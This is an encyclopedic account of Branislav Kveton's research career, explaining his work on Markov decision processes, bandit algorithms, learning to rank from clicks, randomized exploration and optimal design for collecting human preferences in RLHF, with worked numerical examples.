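# Branislav Kveton: a research career from bandit algorithms to learning from human preferences

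## 2002–2014: Doctoral work at Pittsburgh and first posts at Intel and Technicolor

Branislav Kveton is a machine learning researcher at Adobe Research in San Jose, California. He is best known for his work on bandit algorithms, which learn by trying actions and see a reward only for the actions they try. In recent years he has applied the same statistical methods to human feedback on generative models, which produce text or images. ML Anthology's index page, *Kveton, Branislav*, lists 95 of his machine learning papers. The dates below come from his Adobe page, *Branislav Kveton*.

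| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| until 2006 | Graduate student, Intelligent Systems Program, University of Pittsburgh |
| 2006–2011 | Intel Research |
| 2011–2014 | Technicolor's research center |
| 2014–2018 | Adobe Research |
| 2018–2021 | Google Research |
| 2021–2024 | Amazon |
| since 2024 | Adobe Research |

On the same page he describes his subject as algorithms that learn incrementally, run in real time and get close to the best solution as observations accumulate. In his doctoral work, however, he assumed that a planner already knows how the world behaves, and studied only how to compute a good plan. He began working on learning from streams of data at Intel and on bandits at Technicolor.

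### Planning with discrete and continuous variables

Kveton's doctoral advisor was Milos Hauskrecht, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh whose publications include a 1997 MIT dissertation on planning with imperfect information and a paper on planning the treatment of heart disease. The two worked on Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The model consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. The goal is to find a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

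Most methods go through the value function V\*(x), the expected discounted reward from state x onward under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V\*(x) = maxₐ [ R(x, a) + γ E V\*(x′) ],

where R is the reward and x′ the random next state. A planner who knows V\* needs to look only one step ahead. The trouble is computing it.

*Solving Factored MDPs with Hybrid State and Action Variables* (2006), which Kveton wrote with Hauskrecht and Carlos Guestrin, then at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the example of a network administrator who looks after four computers connected in a ring. One is a server whose health counts double. Failures spread along the ring, and at each step the administrator can reboot one machine or do nothing. If every machine is either up or down, four machines have 16 possible states and thirty have more than a billion. If each machine instead has a working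 level anywhere between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many states, and the optimal value function V\* may have no compact form.

The usual approach was to lay a grid over the continuous variables and treat each grid point as a state. With nine levels per machine, the grid has 6,561 points for four machines and about 3.5 billion for ten. A coarse grid takes less computation but can lead to a bad policy.

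The alternative of Kveton and colleagues, hybrid approximate linear programming, drops the attempt to store a value for every state. It writes the value function as a weighted sum of a few chosen "basis functions":

V(x) ≈ w₀ + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

For the ring, they used one basis function for each computer's level and one for each connection, equal to the product of the two neighbors' levels. With the constant term, there are nine numbers to find.

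Linear programming, which minimizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, finds the weights. The inequalities require, for every state and action, that V(x) be at least R(x, a) + γ E V(x′). Any function that meets all of them lies on or above the true V\*. Minimizing the average of V therefore pushes the approximation down toward V\* as far as the basis functions allow. The program remains linear even if the basis functions are curved in the state, because it solves only for the weights, and both the objective and the inequalities are linear in the weights.

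Each inequality contains an expectation over the next state, which is an integral when variables are continuous. To avoid numerical integration, the method restricts transitions to mixtures of beta distributions (a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1) and basis functions to polynomials, piecewise linear functions or beta densities. The integrals then have exact formulas. A continuous state space also yields infinitely many inequalities. One can enforce only a random sample of them, or only those on a grid. A third option is to start with a few, solve the program, add an inequality that the solution violates, and solve again. To find violated inequalities, the team used a Markov chain simulation that tends to move toward large violations without discretizing the continuous variables.

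On the four-computer ring, with 6,561 grid points, the new method reached an expected discounted reward of 52.1 in 2 seconds. Grid-based value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation at the grid points, took 2,216 seconds to reach nearly the same reward, 52.0. An administrator who always reboots the server earns 47.6, and one who does nothing earns 25.0. The basis functions suited this problem unusually well, so the method reached 52.1 even on the coarsest grid. With only ten randomly placed points, it scored 45.2 and value iteration scored 47.5, a difference within the noise.

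A second set of experiments, in which an operator routes water through an irrigation network, uses harder problems and gives better evidence of how the methods scale. On a three-by-three grid of channels, where many variables interact, the violation search earned 73.2 in 2,012 seconds, while the finest discretized version the team reported earned 61.9 in 9,443 seconds.

The theory behind these results is weaker than the experiments. The average error of the solution is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the worst-case error of the best possible weights, a factor of 40 at the γ of 0.95 used in the experiments. Kveton and colleagues concede that the bound is rarely tight, and nobody can evaluate it without knowing V\*. The bound does show that the quality of the solution depends heavily on the basis functions, which at this stage a person usually chose by hand.

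*Solving Factored MDPs with Continuous and Discrete Variables* (Guestrin, Hauskrecht and Kveton, 2004), a conference forerunner, dates from Guestrin's time at Intel's research center in Berkeley. Intel also supported Kveton in the summers of 2005 and 2006, and he joined its research arm in 2006.

### Intel: small devices and few labels

The first Intel project was also a decision problem, but with much tighter limits on computation. A mobile device saves battery by putting idle components to sleep, but waking them takes time. The standard policy puts a component to sleep after a fixed period without activity. A shorter timeout saves more power but makes the user wait more often. In *Adaptive Timeout Policies for Fast Fine-Grained Power Management*, Kveton, Gandhi and colleagues (2007) let the timeout adapt instead. Their policies cut the delay of fixed timeouts by nearly half at the same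 power savings. Each decision took under a millisecond, and the method was simple enough for a microcontroller. The policies were tested on two recorded traces of processor activity, with more than 10 million entries each, rather than on a deployed phone.

The second project dealt with learning when labels are scarce. Michal Valko, then in Pittsburgh's computer science department, worked on it with Kveton and two others, and they presented it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in 2010. They considered systems such as a face recognizer that gets a few labeled pictures at the start and then an endless stream of unlabeled ones. It must name each face as it arrives and gets no feedback on its answers. It can learn from the unlabeled pictures only by comparing them, since pictures that resemble each other probably show the same person.

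A known method, the harmonic solution, applies this idea to a graph in which every picture is a node and the weight of an edge measures how similar two pictures are. Labeled nodes keep their labels, say +1 and −1, and every unlabeled node takes the weighted average of its neighbors' values. Solving the resulting system of linear equations gives each unlabeled node a value, whose sign is the predicted label. The system grows with each new picture, and solving it at step t takes on the order of t³ operations, so the method would soon be too slow for a camera's stream.

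*Online Semi-Supervised Learning on Quantized Graphs* (Valko, Kveton and colleagues, 2012) describes an algorithm that keeps at most k representative points and counts the pictures each one represents. A new picture within distance R of a representative adds one to its count, and any other picture becomes a new representative. When there are more than k representatives, the algorithm multiplies R by a constant m greater than 1 and merges those that are now too close together. No picture is ever farther than Rm/(m − 1) from the point that represents it, which is 2R when m = 2.

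Identical points can be merged without changing the result. Valko and colleagues show this by treating the graph as an electrical circuit in which edge weights are conductances. Identical nodes have the same voltage, so one node can replace them if their parallel conductances are added. Weighting the small graph by the number of points merged into each node therefore gives exactly the same answer as the large graph. The only error comes from moving each picture to its representative, and the computation per step falls to order k³, however long the stream has been running.

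The paper also bounds the total prediction error by splitting it into the error of the harmonic solution itself, the error from seeing only part of the graph so far, and the error from merging. The authors state that the bounds are not tight. The bound on the second error relies on a regularizer that shrinks all predictions toward zero, so the solutions on the partial and full graphs agree largely because both are small. The method still outperformed earlier ones on face and character recognition.

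### Bandits and the move to Technicolor

In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, the learner influences what it observes, which a recognizer of this kind never does. In each round, the learner picks one of several actions and observes a reward only for that one. Unlike the administrator in the doctoral work, it does not know the reward probabilities in advance.

Suppose a website recommends one of two films to each visitor and earns a reward of 1 if the visitor watches it. After 1,000 visitors, film A has been watched 480 times in 800 recommendations, an average reward of 0.60, and film B 100 times in 200, an average of 0.50. B's average is less certain because it rests on less data. If B's true rate were 0.65, a site that always recommended A from then on would keep earning less than it could. Trying uncertain actions to learn about them is called exploration.

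Exploration adds to regret, which is the expected reward lost, over all rounds, by not always taking the best action. If the true rates are 0.60 and 0.50, each showing of B adds 0.10 to the regret, for a total of 20 over the 200 showings so far. If a site kept picking a film at random in 10% of rounds, its regret would grow in proportion to the number of visitors, so good algorithms explore less as they learn.

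An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the action whose value could plausibly be highest, given the data so far. A common version adds a margin of √(2 ln t / s) to each action's average, where t is the number of rounds so far and s is the number of times the learner has tried that action. A's margin is 0.13, which gives a bound of 0.73. B has a margin of 0.26 and a bound of 0.76, so the learner shows B. If B's average stayed at 0.50, about 60 more showings would shrink its margin enough for the rule to pick A again.

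Thompson sampling handles the same uncertainty by randomizing. The learner draws a plausible set of values from its current beliefs and takes the action that is best under that draw. Here, starting from uniform beliefs about both rates, it would choose B in roughly one round in 200. The UCB rule with this margin requires much more evidence to rule out B.

With thousands of films, neither rule gets far if it treats each one separately. Bandit research at Technicolor, and much of Kveton's work since, looks for structure that lets a learner get by with fewer tries. Kveton lists graphs first among the structures in his early bandit work. *Leveraging Side Observations in Stochastic Bandits*, which he wrote with Stéphane Caron, Marc Lelarge and Smriti Bhagat for UAI 2012, considers a graph in which taking one action also reveals the rewards of its neighbors, so the learner can explore part of the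 graph without trying every action in it. In *Spectral Bandits for Smooth Graph Functions*, from the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2014, Valko, Rémi Munos, Kveton and Tomáš Kocák instead assume that neighbors in the graph have similar expected rewards. The learner sees only the reward of its own action, but that reward also helps it estimate the rewards of nearby items. The face recognizer relies on the same assumption of smoothness over a graph.

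### Matroid bandits

Many practical problems involve choosing a set of items, such as the links of a network or a page of films. There are usually far too many possible sets to treat each one as a separate action. In *Matroid Bandits*, Kveton, Wen and colleagues (2014) identified a class of these problems that is almost as easy as choosing single items. Zheng Wen had been Kveton's co-author since 2013, and all five authors worked at Technicolor's laboratory in Los Altos.

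A matroid is a collection of items together with a rule for which sets of them are allowed, or "independent". The empty set is independent, and so is every subset of an independent set. If one independent set has one item more than another, some item from the larger set can be added to the smaller one to form another independent set. For example, the links of a computer network form a matroid if a set of links counts as independent when it contains no loop. The largest independent sets, called bases, are then the spanning trees, which connect every machine without redundant links. All bases of a matroid have the same number of items, K.

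Suppose each item has a known weight and the goal is to find the basis with the largest total weight. A greedy method goes through the items from heaviest to lightest, taking each one that keeps the set independent. This method does not always find the largest total. If the allowed choices are item a alone, worth 3, or items b and c together, worth 2 each, the greedy method takes a and misses the total of 4. These choices do not form a matroid, since neither b nor c can be added to a.

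In a matroid, the third condition rules out such traps. Suppose the greedy basis and another basis are both sorted from heaviest to lightest, and the other basis has the heavier item at some position k. Its first k items form an independent set with one more item than the first k − 1 greedy choices, so one of those k items could be added to these choices. But that item is heavier than the greedy algorithm's kth choice, so the algorithm would have chosen it first. The greedy basis is therefore at least as heavy at every position, and hence in total.

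In a matroid bandit the learner knows which sets are independent but not the weights, which vary at random from round to round. The algorithm, Optimistic Matroid Maximization, is the greedy method with guesses in place of weights:

1. Compute an upper confidence bound for every item, as for the two films.
2. Sort the items by these bounds and add them greedily, skipping any that would break independence.
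3. Use the resulting basis, observe the weight of each item in it, and update those items' averages and counts.

The last step provides semi-bandit feedback, meaning that the learner observes how each chosen item did, not only the total. The computation in each round is comparable to sorting the list. Researchers have since tried to reduce this computation further, and *Efficient Matroid Bandit Linear Optimization Leveraging Unimodality* (2025) cites a 2024 paper on doing it in sublinear time.

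Kveton and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is unsurprising given earlier UCB methods for choosing sets, but their regret analysis is new. Because all bases have the same size, the analysis can pair each item the algorithm chose with an item of the best basis that it could have chosen at the same step. If it chose a worse item instead, that item must have had the higher upper confidence bound, which stops happening once the algorithm has tried the item often enough. The analysis can therefore count each mistake against a single item instead of a whole set.

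With L items and a smallest weight difference of Δ between a wrong item and a better one, the regret after n rounds is at most of order (L/Δ) log n. The earlier bound for the general problem was K² times larger. In a network of 315 machines, each spanning tree has 314 links, so K is 314 and K² is almost 100,000. This factor compares the guarantees, not the performance of running systems. The new guarantee cannot be improved much, because the authors prove a lower bound of the same form for one family of matroids.

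Their experiments included six real Internet provider networks, where the task was to learn the spanning tree with the lowest total delay. The delays came from recorded data with simulated noise. On the 315-machine network, the best tree has a total delay of 629.9 milliseconds. Over 1,000 rounds, the algorithm averaged 641.2 milliseconds, compared with 676.7 for a baseline that explores at random 10% of the time. The algorithm learned quickly partly because the networks are sparse, so a few trees cover every link. Another experiment used ratings of 100 films. As a rough measure of variety, a set of films counted as independent if no film's list of genres was a linear combination of the others'. The algorithm needed about 10,000 rounds to outperform the baseline in this experiment, compared with fewer than ten on the provider networks.

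The method's remaining weakness is that it scales poorly with the number of items, L. Regret grows at least with the square root of L because the algorithm has to learn about each item separately, and the authors call the method impractical when L is large. They suggest modeling an item's weight as a linear function of its features, so that trying one film also provides information about films the algorithm has never shown.

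## 2014–2021: Ranking from clicks at Adobe and randomized exploration at Google

At Adobe, Kveton worked on bandit algorithms that learn about individual items instead of sets of items, even when the only feedback is a click. A website that shows 4 of its 100 items on a page has 3,921,225 possible sets, so an algorithm that treated each set as a separate action would need almost four million visitors to try each one once. At Google, he turned to exploration methods that also work with models as complicated as neural networks.

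His three most frequent co-authors on ML Anthology's list of 95 papers are Wen (22 papers), Csaba Szepesvári of the University of Alberta (16) and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh (13). Wen and Szepesvári co-wrote most of the ranking papers discussed here, and Szepesvári and Ghavamzadeh co-wrote most of those on randomized exploration.

### Learning about items instead of sets

Semi-bandit feedback gives the reward of each item shown. If a set's reward is the sum of its items' rewards, the learner can estimate the rewards of all 3.9 million sets from 100 averages, one per item. Showing every item once takes only 25 visitors, who see four items each.

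Matroid bandits already covered this example, because the sets of at most four items form a matroid. Routes through a network generally do not form one, since swapping one link for another usually breaks the route. In *Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, Kveton, Ashkan and colleagues (2014) allowed any rule about which sets are permitted. They analyzed an existing algorithm, CombUCB1, which computes an upper confidence bound for every item and picks the permitted set with the highest total. Finding that set requires a solver for the same problem with known rewards, such as a method for finding the best route.

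They proved that the regret after n rounds is at most of order

(KL/Δ) log n,

where L is the number of items, K is the largest number of items in a permitted set, and Δ is the difference in expected reward between the best set and the next best. The best earlier bound was K times larger.

The improvement comes from counting mistakes more carefully. When the algorithm picks a set that is worse by Δ, the confidence margins of the wrong items must add up to at least Δ/2, except in rare rounds when a confidence interval fails. If K items share this uncertainty evenly, each must be observed on the order of K² log n / Δ² times before such mistakes stop. Earlier proofs attributed each mistake to a single item, but each of these mistakes gives an observation of all K uncertain items at once, so the algorithm gathers the necessary data after 1/K as many mistakes. If one item accounts for most of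 the uncertainty, it needs far fewer observations. The proof covers the cases in between with an infinite series of such counts.

To show that no algorithm can do much better, the team divided the L items into L/K separate routes and gave all the links on a route the same reward in any round. Seeing each link's reward then gives no more information than seeing the reward for the whole route. On this problem, any algorithm that does reasonably well on all semi-bandit problems must eventually have a regret of at least K(L − K)/(4Δ) · log n. The two bounds are "tight" in that they have the same form, but their constants differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The team notes that it showed this match only for problems in which every wrong set is equally bad.

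Both bounds become useless as Δ approaches zero. For that case, the paper gives an upper bound that does not depend on Δ, of order √(KLn log n), and a lower bound of order √(KLn).

### Cascading bandits

Search engines get less feedback than this. If a user clicks on the second result and leaves, the engine learns nothing about the fifth, which the user may never have seen. In *Cascading Bandits*, Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2015) built a bandit problem around the established cascade model, in which a user reads a list from the top, clicks on the first attractive item and stops. Each item has a fixed probability of attracting the user, independent of the other items.

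Suppose three items have attraction probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the page has two slots. A list gets no click only if neither of its items attracts the user. The best list, with the first two items, gets a click with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. The list of the first and third items gets one with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. In the model, the order of the items does not change these probabilities.

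A click at position k shows that the item there attracted the user and the k − 1 items above it did not. It gives no information about the items below. If the user clicks nothing, none of the items attracted them.

This partial feedback is less of a handicap than it seems, because a wrong item adds to the regret only in rounds in which the algorithm also learns about it. In the list of the first and third items, the user reaches the third item half the time. Its probability of attracting the user is then 0.2 lower than the second item's would have been, so the list falls short by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. When the user clicks on the first item, the choice of the item below it does not add to the regret.

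The algorithms themselves are short:

1. Compute an upper confidence bound on each item's attraction probability.
2. Show the K items with the highest bounds.
3. Update the averages of the items down to the click, or of all K items if there was no click.

One version, CascadeUCB1, adds a margin of √(1.5 log t / s) to the average of an item that it has observed s times by round t. Its regret after n rounds is at most

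Σ (12/Δₑ) log n + (π²/3) L,

where the sum runs over the L − K items outside the best list and Δₑ is the difference in attraction probability between item e and the weakest item on the best list. For 4 slots and 100 items, the sum has 96 terms. In the three-item example it has one, with Δₑ = 0.2, and the guarantee for 10,000 visitors is a regret of about 560 clicks. Always showing the first and third items would lose 1,000.

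The other version, CascadeKL-UCB, uses confidence intervals designed for yes-or-no outcomes, which are narrower when the probability of a yes is close to 0 or 1. The narrower intervals matter in practice because most web pages attract few users. Kveton and colleagues proved a lower bound that matches CascadeKL-UCB's guarantee up to a factor of log(1/Δ) when the good items each have an attraction probability of about 1/K.

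In their simulations, the good items attracted users with probability 0.2 and the others with probability 0.05. With 16 items and two slots, CascadeKL-UCB got 358 fewer clicks over 100,000 rounds than the best list would have, a loss of about 1%, and CascadeUCB1 got 1,290 fewer. Doubling the number of items roughly doubled both losses. With eight slots instead of two, the losses fell to 149 and 575 clicks.

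Another experiment used a less natural order, with the lowest confidence bounds at the top. In the three-item example, a user who sees the third item first goes on to the other item 90% of the time, so the algorithm learns more from each visit. This order reduced regret in 17 of 18 comparisons, and with 16 items and eight slots it cut CascadeKL-UCB's loss from 149 clicks to 60. Kveton and his coauthors could not explain the size of the effect with their theory, and they warned that poor results at the top might annoy real users.

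They also simulated users who click several times and may give up early, which violates the model's assumptions. CascadeKL-UCB treated the last click as a sign of satisfaction. Its regret still leveled off and was about a third of that of a "ranked bandit", an older method that runs a separate bandit algorithm for each slot. These results are encouraging, but every user in the paper was simulated from a simple formula.

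### More clicks and weaker assumptions

The cascade model leaves out users who click on several results. It also treats every click as a success, although a user may open a page, find it useless and return to the list. Katariya, Kveton and colleagues used the dependent click model in *DCM Bandits* (2016). In this model, a user who clicks on a result either leaves satisfied or continues down the list, and the probability of leaving depends on the result's position.

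The search engine cannot observe whether the user was satisfied. Suppose it shows four results and the user clicks on the second and third. The clicks are the same whether the user found the answer in the third result or returned to the list, saw nothing attractive in the fourth and gave up.

Katariya and colleagues avoided having to tell these cases apart. The best list puts the most attractive item in the position where a click is most likely to end the search, the next most attractive item in the next such position, and so on. To build it, the algorithm needs only the order of the leaving probabilities, which they assume is known. It can learn the attraction probabilities from the items down to the last click, since the user must have read that far.

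They tested the algorithm on models fitted to 20 frequent queries from the logs of Yandex, the Russian search engine. After 10,000 rounds its regret was at most half that of the best ranked bandit. The assumed order of positions was wrong for some queries, but this was a mild test of the assumption. In most of the fitted models one result was much more attractive than the rest, so any list with that result at the top did well.

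Lattimore, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *TopRank*, dropped the commitment to a particular click model. Tor Lattimore and Szepesvári were at DeepMind, Kveton had moved to Google, and Shuai Li was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their assumptions cover the cascade model as well as the position-based model, in which the chance of a click depends on an item and its position but not on the other items. They require that:

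- users never click on items they cannot see;
- sorting items by attractiveness gives the most clicks;
- putting a less attractive item in a slot, by swapping it with a better one, lowers that slot's chance of a click at least in proportion;
- a slot holding an equally attractive item gets no fewer clicks in any other list than in the best one.

TopRank begins with all items in one block and shuffles them at random. Any two items in a block are equally likely to appear in each of its slots, so over many rounds neither benefits from its position. TopRank counts the rounds in which the user clicked on exactly one of the two, and when one item's lead is too large to be chance, it records that item as better. In a run of a million rounds, if the user clicked on exactly one of the two in 1,000 rounds, those clicks would have to split about 597 to 403 for TopRank to record a winner.

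The algorithm uses these records to divide the items into blocks. Suppose there are five items and four slots, and the algorithm has found that item 3 is worse than item 1 and that item 5 is worse than items 2 and 3. Items 1, 2 and 4 then share the top three slots in random order, item 3 takes the fourth, and item 5 does not appear. Item 5 can still return if the algorithm later finds that item 4 is worse than items 2 and 3, because the last slot will then go to either item 4 or item 5, chosen at random.

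The paper's Yandex experiments show that a more general algorithm can have higher regret than a simpler one. The team fitted both click models to 60 frequent queries and had each algorithm rerank ten results for five slots. Under the cascade model, CascadeKL-UCB had about a third of TopRank's regret. Under the position-based model, it learned very good rankings for about two thirds of the queries but kept losing clicks at a constant rate on the others. Even so, its average regret stayed at or below TopRank's for about four million rounds. For a query with less traffic than that, the simpler algorithm could be the better choice even when its model is wrong. TopRank clearly improved on BatchRank, an earlier general algorithm by Kveton, Ghavamzadeh and others. Its regret was about a third of BatchRank's under the cascade model and 30% lower under the position-based model.

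Kveton writes on his Adobe page that his ranking algorithms are robust and "remain the state of the art". Later work by others partly supports this. *TopRank+* (2020) refines TopRank, and *Cascading Hybrid Bandits* (2019) extends the cascade approach to lists that should be diverse as well as relevant. Researchers evidently kept building on these algorithms, but a comparison with the best newer methods would be stronger evidence. The claim of robustness also needs qualifying, because TopRank's guarantee covers many kinds of honest user but assumes that nobody manipulates the clicks. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) shows that false clicks can lead TopRank to record contradictory comparisons, after which it behaves randomly.

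### Exploring with made-up rewards

The ranking algorithms rely on confidence bounds, which are easy to compute for an average. For a neural network that predicts rewards from a user's history, nobody knew how to compute accurate bounds efficiently, and the random draws that Thompson sampling needs took a lot of computation to approximate. Many practical systems therefore explored by choosing random actions at a hand-tuned rate.

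Bootstrapping looked like a solution. For each action, the learner draws a sample with replacement from the rewards it has seen, equal in number to those rewards, and uses the sample's average as its estimate. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. The random sampling provides the exploration, and the method works with any model that can be fitted to data. But *New Insights into Bootstrapping for Bandits* (2018) points out that the method had little theory behind it.

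In *Garbage In, Reward Out*, Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2018) showed that the plain version can fail permanently. Suppose a site shows each of two films once, and visitors watch them with probabilities 0.60 and 0.50. With probability 0.40, the first visitor ignores the better film, so its history is a single 0. Every sample from that history is 0, so the film's estimate stays at 0 until the site shows it again. The other film's estimate is never below 0, so if a fixed rule, chosen at random in advance, breaks ties in that film's favor, the better film never returns. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.40, or 20%, so the expected regret is at least 0.02 per round forever. Showing each film several times at the start makes this failure less likely but still possible.

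Their algorithm, Giro, adds "pseudo-rewards" to the history. In its simplest form, it adds one 0 and one 1 for each real reward. After its bad start, the better film then has the history 0, 0, 1. A sample of three drawn with replacement from that history contains at least one 1 about 70% of the time, so the film can be shown again.

The pseudo-rewards distort every action's estimate in the same way. An action with true average μ has an estimate near (μ + 1)/3, so averages of 0.60 and 0.50 become 0.533 and 0.50. The difference shrinks to a third, but the order stays the same. Because the learner adds pseudo-rewards at a constant rate, they keep producing enough variation to offset an unlucky history, and this variation still fades as real data accumulate.

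For yes-or-no rewards, the authors proved that Giro's regret grows only with log n, like that of UCB1, the standard UCB algorithm. But with one pair of pseudo-rewards per real reward, their bound contains a factor of about e²⁴, or more than 20 billion. They consider the bound loose, and the experiments support this view. Giro outperformed UCB1 in every test with ten actions. It beat Thompson sampling only when rewards ranged between 0 and 1 and Giro used a tenth as many pseudo-rewards, a setting the proof does not cover.

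Giro's main advantage is that it also works with other models of reward. On three classification datasets, the team ran it with linear, logistic and neural network models, changing only the model. Linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling did worst. A carefully tuned rule that explores at random matched the linear version of Giro on two datasets and fell behind on the third. The drawback is that Giro generally has to resample its whole history every round.

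*Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2019) avoided this slowdown by keeping the real rewards unchanged and adding fresh coin flips, worth 0 or 1, to each action's history in every round. A computer can draw the sum of the flips in one step, so the rounds do not get slower. With 1.1 flips per real reward, the method was competitive with Thompson sampling, but with 0.5 its regret could grow linearly. *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019) extended the method to rewards that are linear in an action's features.

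### Learning where to start

Thompson sampling also needs a prior, the learner's beliefs about the actions before it has any data. A good prior reduces the exploration needed, but a designer may not know which prior is right. The designer of a film site, for example, might believe that most users strongly prefer one genre but not know which. *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that learns the prior from a series of related tasks, such as successive users. Most of the team worked at Google, including Craig Boutilier, who had also worked on perturbed histories.

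The algorithm keeps a probability for each candidate prior. At the start of each task, it draws one candidate according to these probabilities and runs ordinary Thompson sampling with it until the task ends. It then raises the probability of the candidates that predicted the observed rewards well.

Suppose the site considers two candidate distributions equally likely. Under Beta(4, 1), the average user has a 0.8 chance of watching a recommended comedy, and under Beta(1, 4), a 0.2 chance. If the first user watches three of four recommended comedies, that record is five times as likely under the first candidate as under the second, so the first candidate's probability rises from 1/2 to 5/6. The site is then more likely to start by recommending comedies to the next user.

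The algorithm can learn only a limited amount about other users from one user's history, however long. In the version for normally distributed rewards, even unlimited data from one user counts as a single observation of the population, so the algorithm needs many users to estimate the prior accurately. In simulations, it adapted quickly, and its regret was comparable to that of Thompson sampling with the true prior. The regret analysis covers only normally distributed rewards. It probably understates how fast the algorithm learns, because it uses just one try of each action per task. The designer must also supply the right probabilities over the candidate priors at the start.

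Later versions dropped the random choice of a prior. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits*, which Kveton wrote with Soumya Basu, Manzil Zaheer and Szepesvári later in 2021, averages over the candidate priors. In its experiments, the method coped with wrong initial probabilities. *Modified Meta-Thompson Sampling for Linear Bandits and Its Bayes Regret Analysis* (2024) uses the center of the learner's current beliefs about the prior. The worked-out versions of the 2021 algorithm use priors with simple mathematical forms. Kveton's later work at Amazon loosened this restriction by using diffusion models as priors.

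## 2021–2024: Choosing which human preferences to collect, at Amazon

A diffusion model generates new examples by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, which it learns to do by training on real examples with added noise. The examples are often images, but they can also be lists of average rewards, one list for each past user of a website. In *Thompson Sampling with Diffusion Generative Prior*, Hsieh, Kveton and colleagues (2023) used a model trained on such lists as the prior for Thompson sampling. For a new user, the algorithm removes noise as usual but also moves the value of each action it has tried toward that action's observed average. In two of three test problems, recommending from 200 items and finding a route through a maze, its regret was about half that of the best alternative. The team cautioned that a complex prior can do harm if it represents the data badly.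 In *Online Posterior Sampling with a Diffusion Prior*, Kveton, Oreshkin and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to rewards that depend on features of the user and the action. The extended method had the lowest regret in simulations built from film ratings, but 100 runs on a small problem took 12 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for ordinary Thompson sampling. They did not bound the regret, but *Diffusion Models Meet Contextual Bandits* (2024) does so for a linear version of the problem.

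Kveton returned to Adobe in 2024, and several papers he had begun with Amazon colleagues, including the second of these, appeared after the move. Most of the others are about human judgments of language models' answers and which of those judgments are worth paying for.

### From comparisons to a preference model

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a formula for a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. People compare answers to the same question, and developers fit a preference model to the comparisons. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the preference model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. People cannot judge every answer produced during training, so the preference model does it instead, and its mistakes can carry over to the language model.

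The usual choice for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a reward r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Only the difference between the rewards matters. If it is 1, a person prefers the better answer 73% of the time.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings of K answers. A person picks the top answer with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks from the remaining answers in the same way until all are ranked. If answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 0.67 and B then beats C with probability 0.73, so the order A, B, C has a probability of about 0.49.

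Kveton's papers with the Amazon group also assume that an answer's reward is a linear function of its features. These features come from embeddings, lists of numbers that an existing model produces to represent the text of each question and answer. The d unknown weights, written θ, are the same for all questions, so a judgment about one question also helps predict judgments about others. The matroid bandit work had suggested this remedy for large numbers of items.

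### Which questions to ask

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of questions, each with K answers, and a budget of n queries. In each query, a person sees one question with its K answers. With absolute feedback, the person gives each answer a noisy score, much as annotators rate search results. With ranking feedback, the person puts the answers in order, and the order follows the Plackett–Luce model. The goal is to rank the answers to all the questions correctly, including questions nobody was asked. Unlike in most of Kveton's bandit work, there is no extra penalty for showing someone a bad answer along the way.

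The team chose the queries by optimal design, a method for choosing which measurements to take so that a model is estimated as precisely as possible. It relies on an information matrix,

V = Σ π(i) AᵢAᵢᵀ,

where π(i) is the share of queries that go to question i. For absolute feedback, the columns of Aᵢ are the feature vectors of the question's answers. For ranking feedback, they are the differences between the feature vectors of each pair of answers. A D-optimal design sets the shares so that the determinant of V is as large as possible. The plausible values of θ form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and a larger determinant means a smaller ellipsoid.

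Suppose there are two unknown weights and three possible questions, with feature vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). The third question measures the same weight as the first, but with half the signal. Asking only the first two questions, equally often, gives V diagonal entries of 0.5 and 0.5 and a determinant of 0.25. Asking all three equally often gives diagonal entries of about 0.417 and 0.333 and a determinant of about 0.139.

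In 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published a theorem showing that the design with the largest determinant also minimizes the largest value of xᵀV⁻¹x over the feature vectors x. That largest value is proportional to the variance of the least precise prediction. In the example, it is 2 for the even split and 3 for equal thirds, so asking all three questions takes 1.5 times as many queries to reach the same worst-case precision. Mukherjee and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for questions that each have several feature vectors.

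With rankings, a comparison is most informative when either answer could win and less so when the outcome is nearly certain, but how certain it is depends on the unknown θ. For two answers, the factor that captures this is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one of them wins. The team replaced the factor with a lower bound, so they could compute the design from the features alone, before collecting any feedback, and send out all the queries at once. The loss is modest for two answers, because their assumptions limit the difference in reward to 2, which keeps the factor between about 0.105 and 0.25. A more adaptive design brought no benefit in their tests with two answers.

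The full algorithm, Dope, has four steps:

1. Compute the shares that maximize the determinant of V.
2. Draw n questions according to those shares and collect feedback on them.
3. Estimate θ, by least squares for scores or by maximum likelihood for rankings.
4. Sort the answers to every question by their estimated rewards.

With d features, there is always an optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, however many are available. For 36 features, that is at most 666 questions.

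For absolute feedback, the squared prediction errors for the answers to any one question add up to at most on the order of d²/n, with high probability. Choosing questions at random does not give this guarantee. If only one question in 10,000 involves a certain feature, random selection picks that question about once in 10,000 queries.

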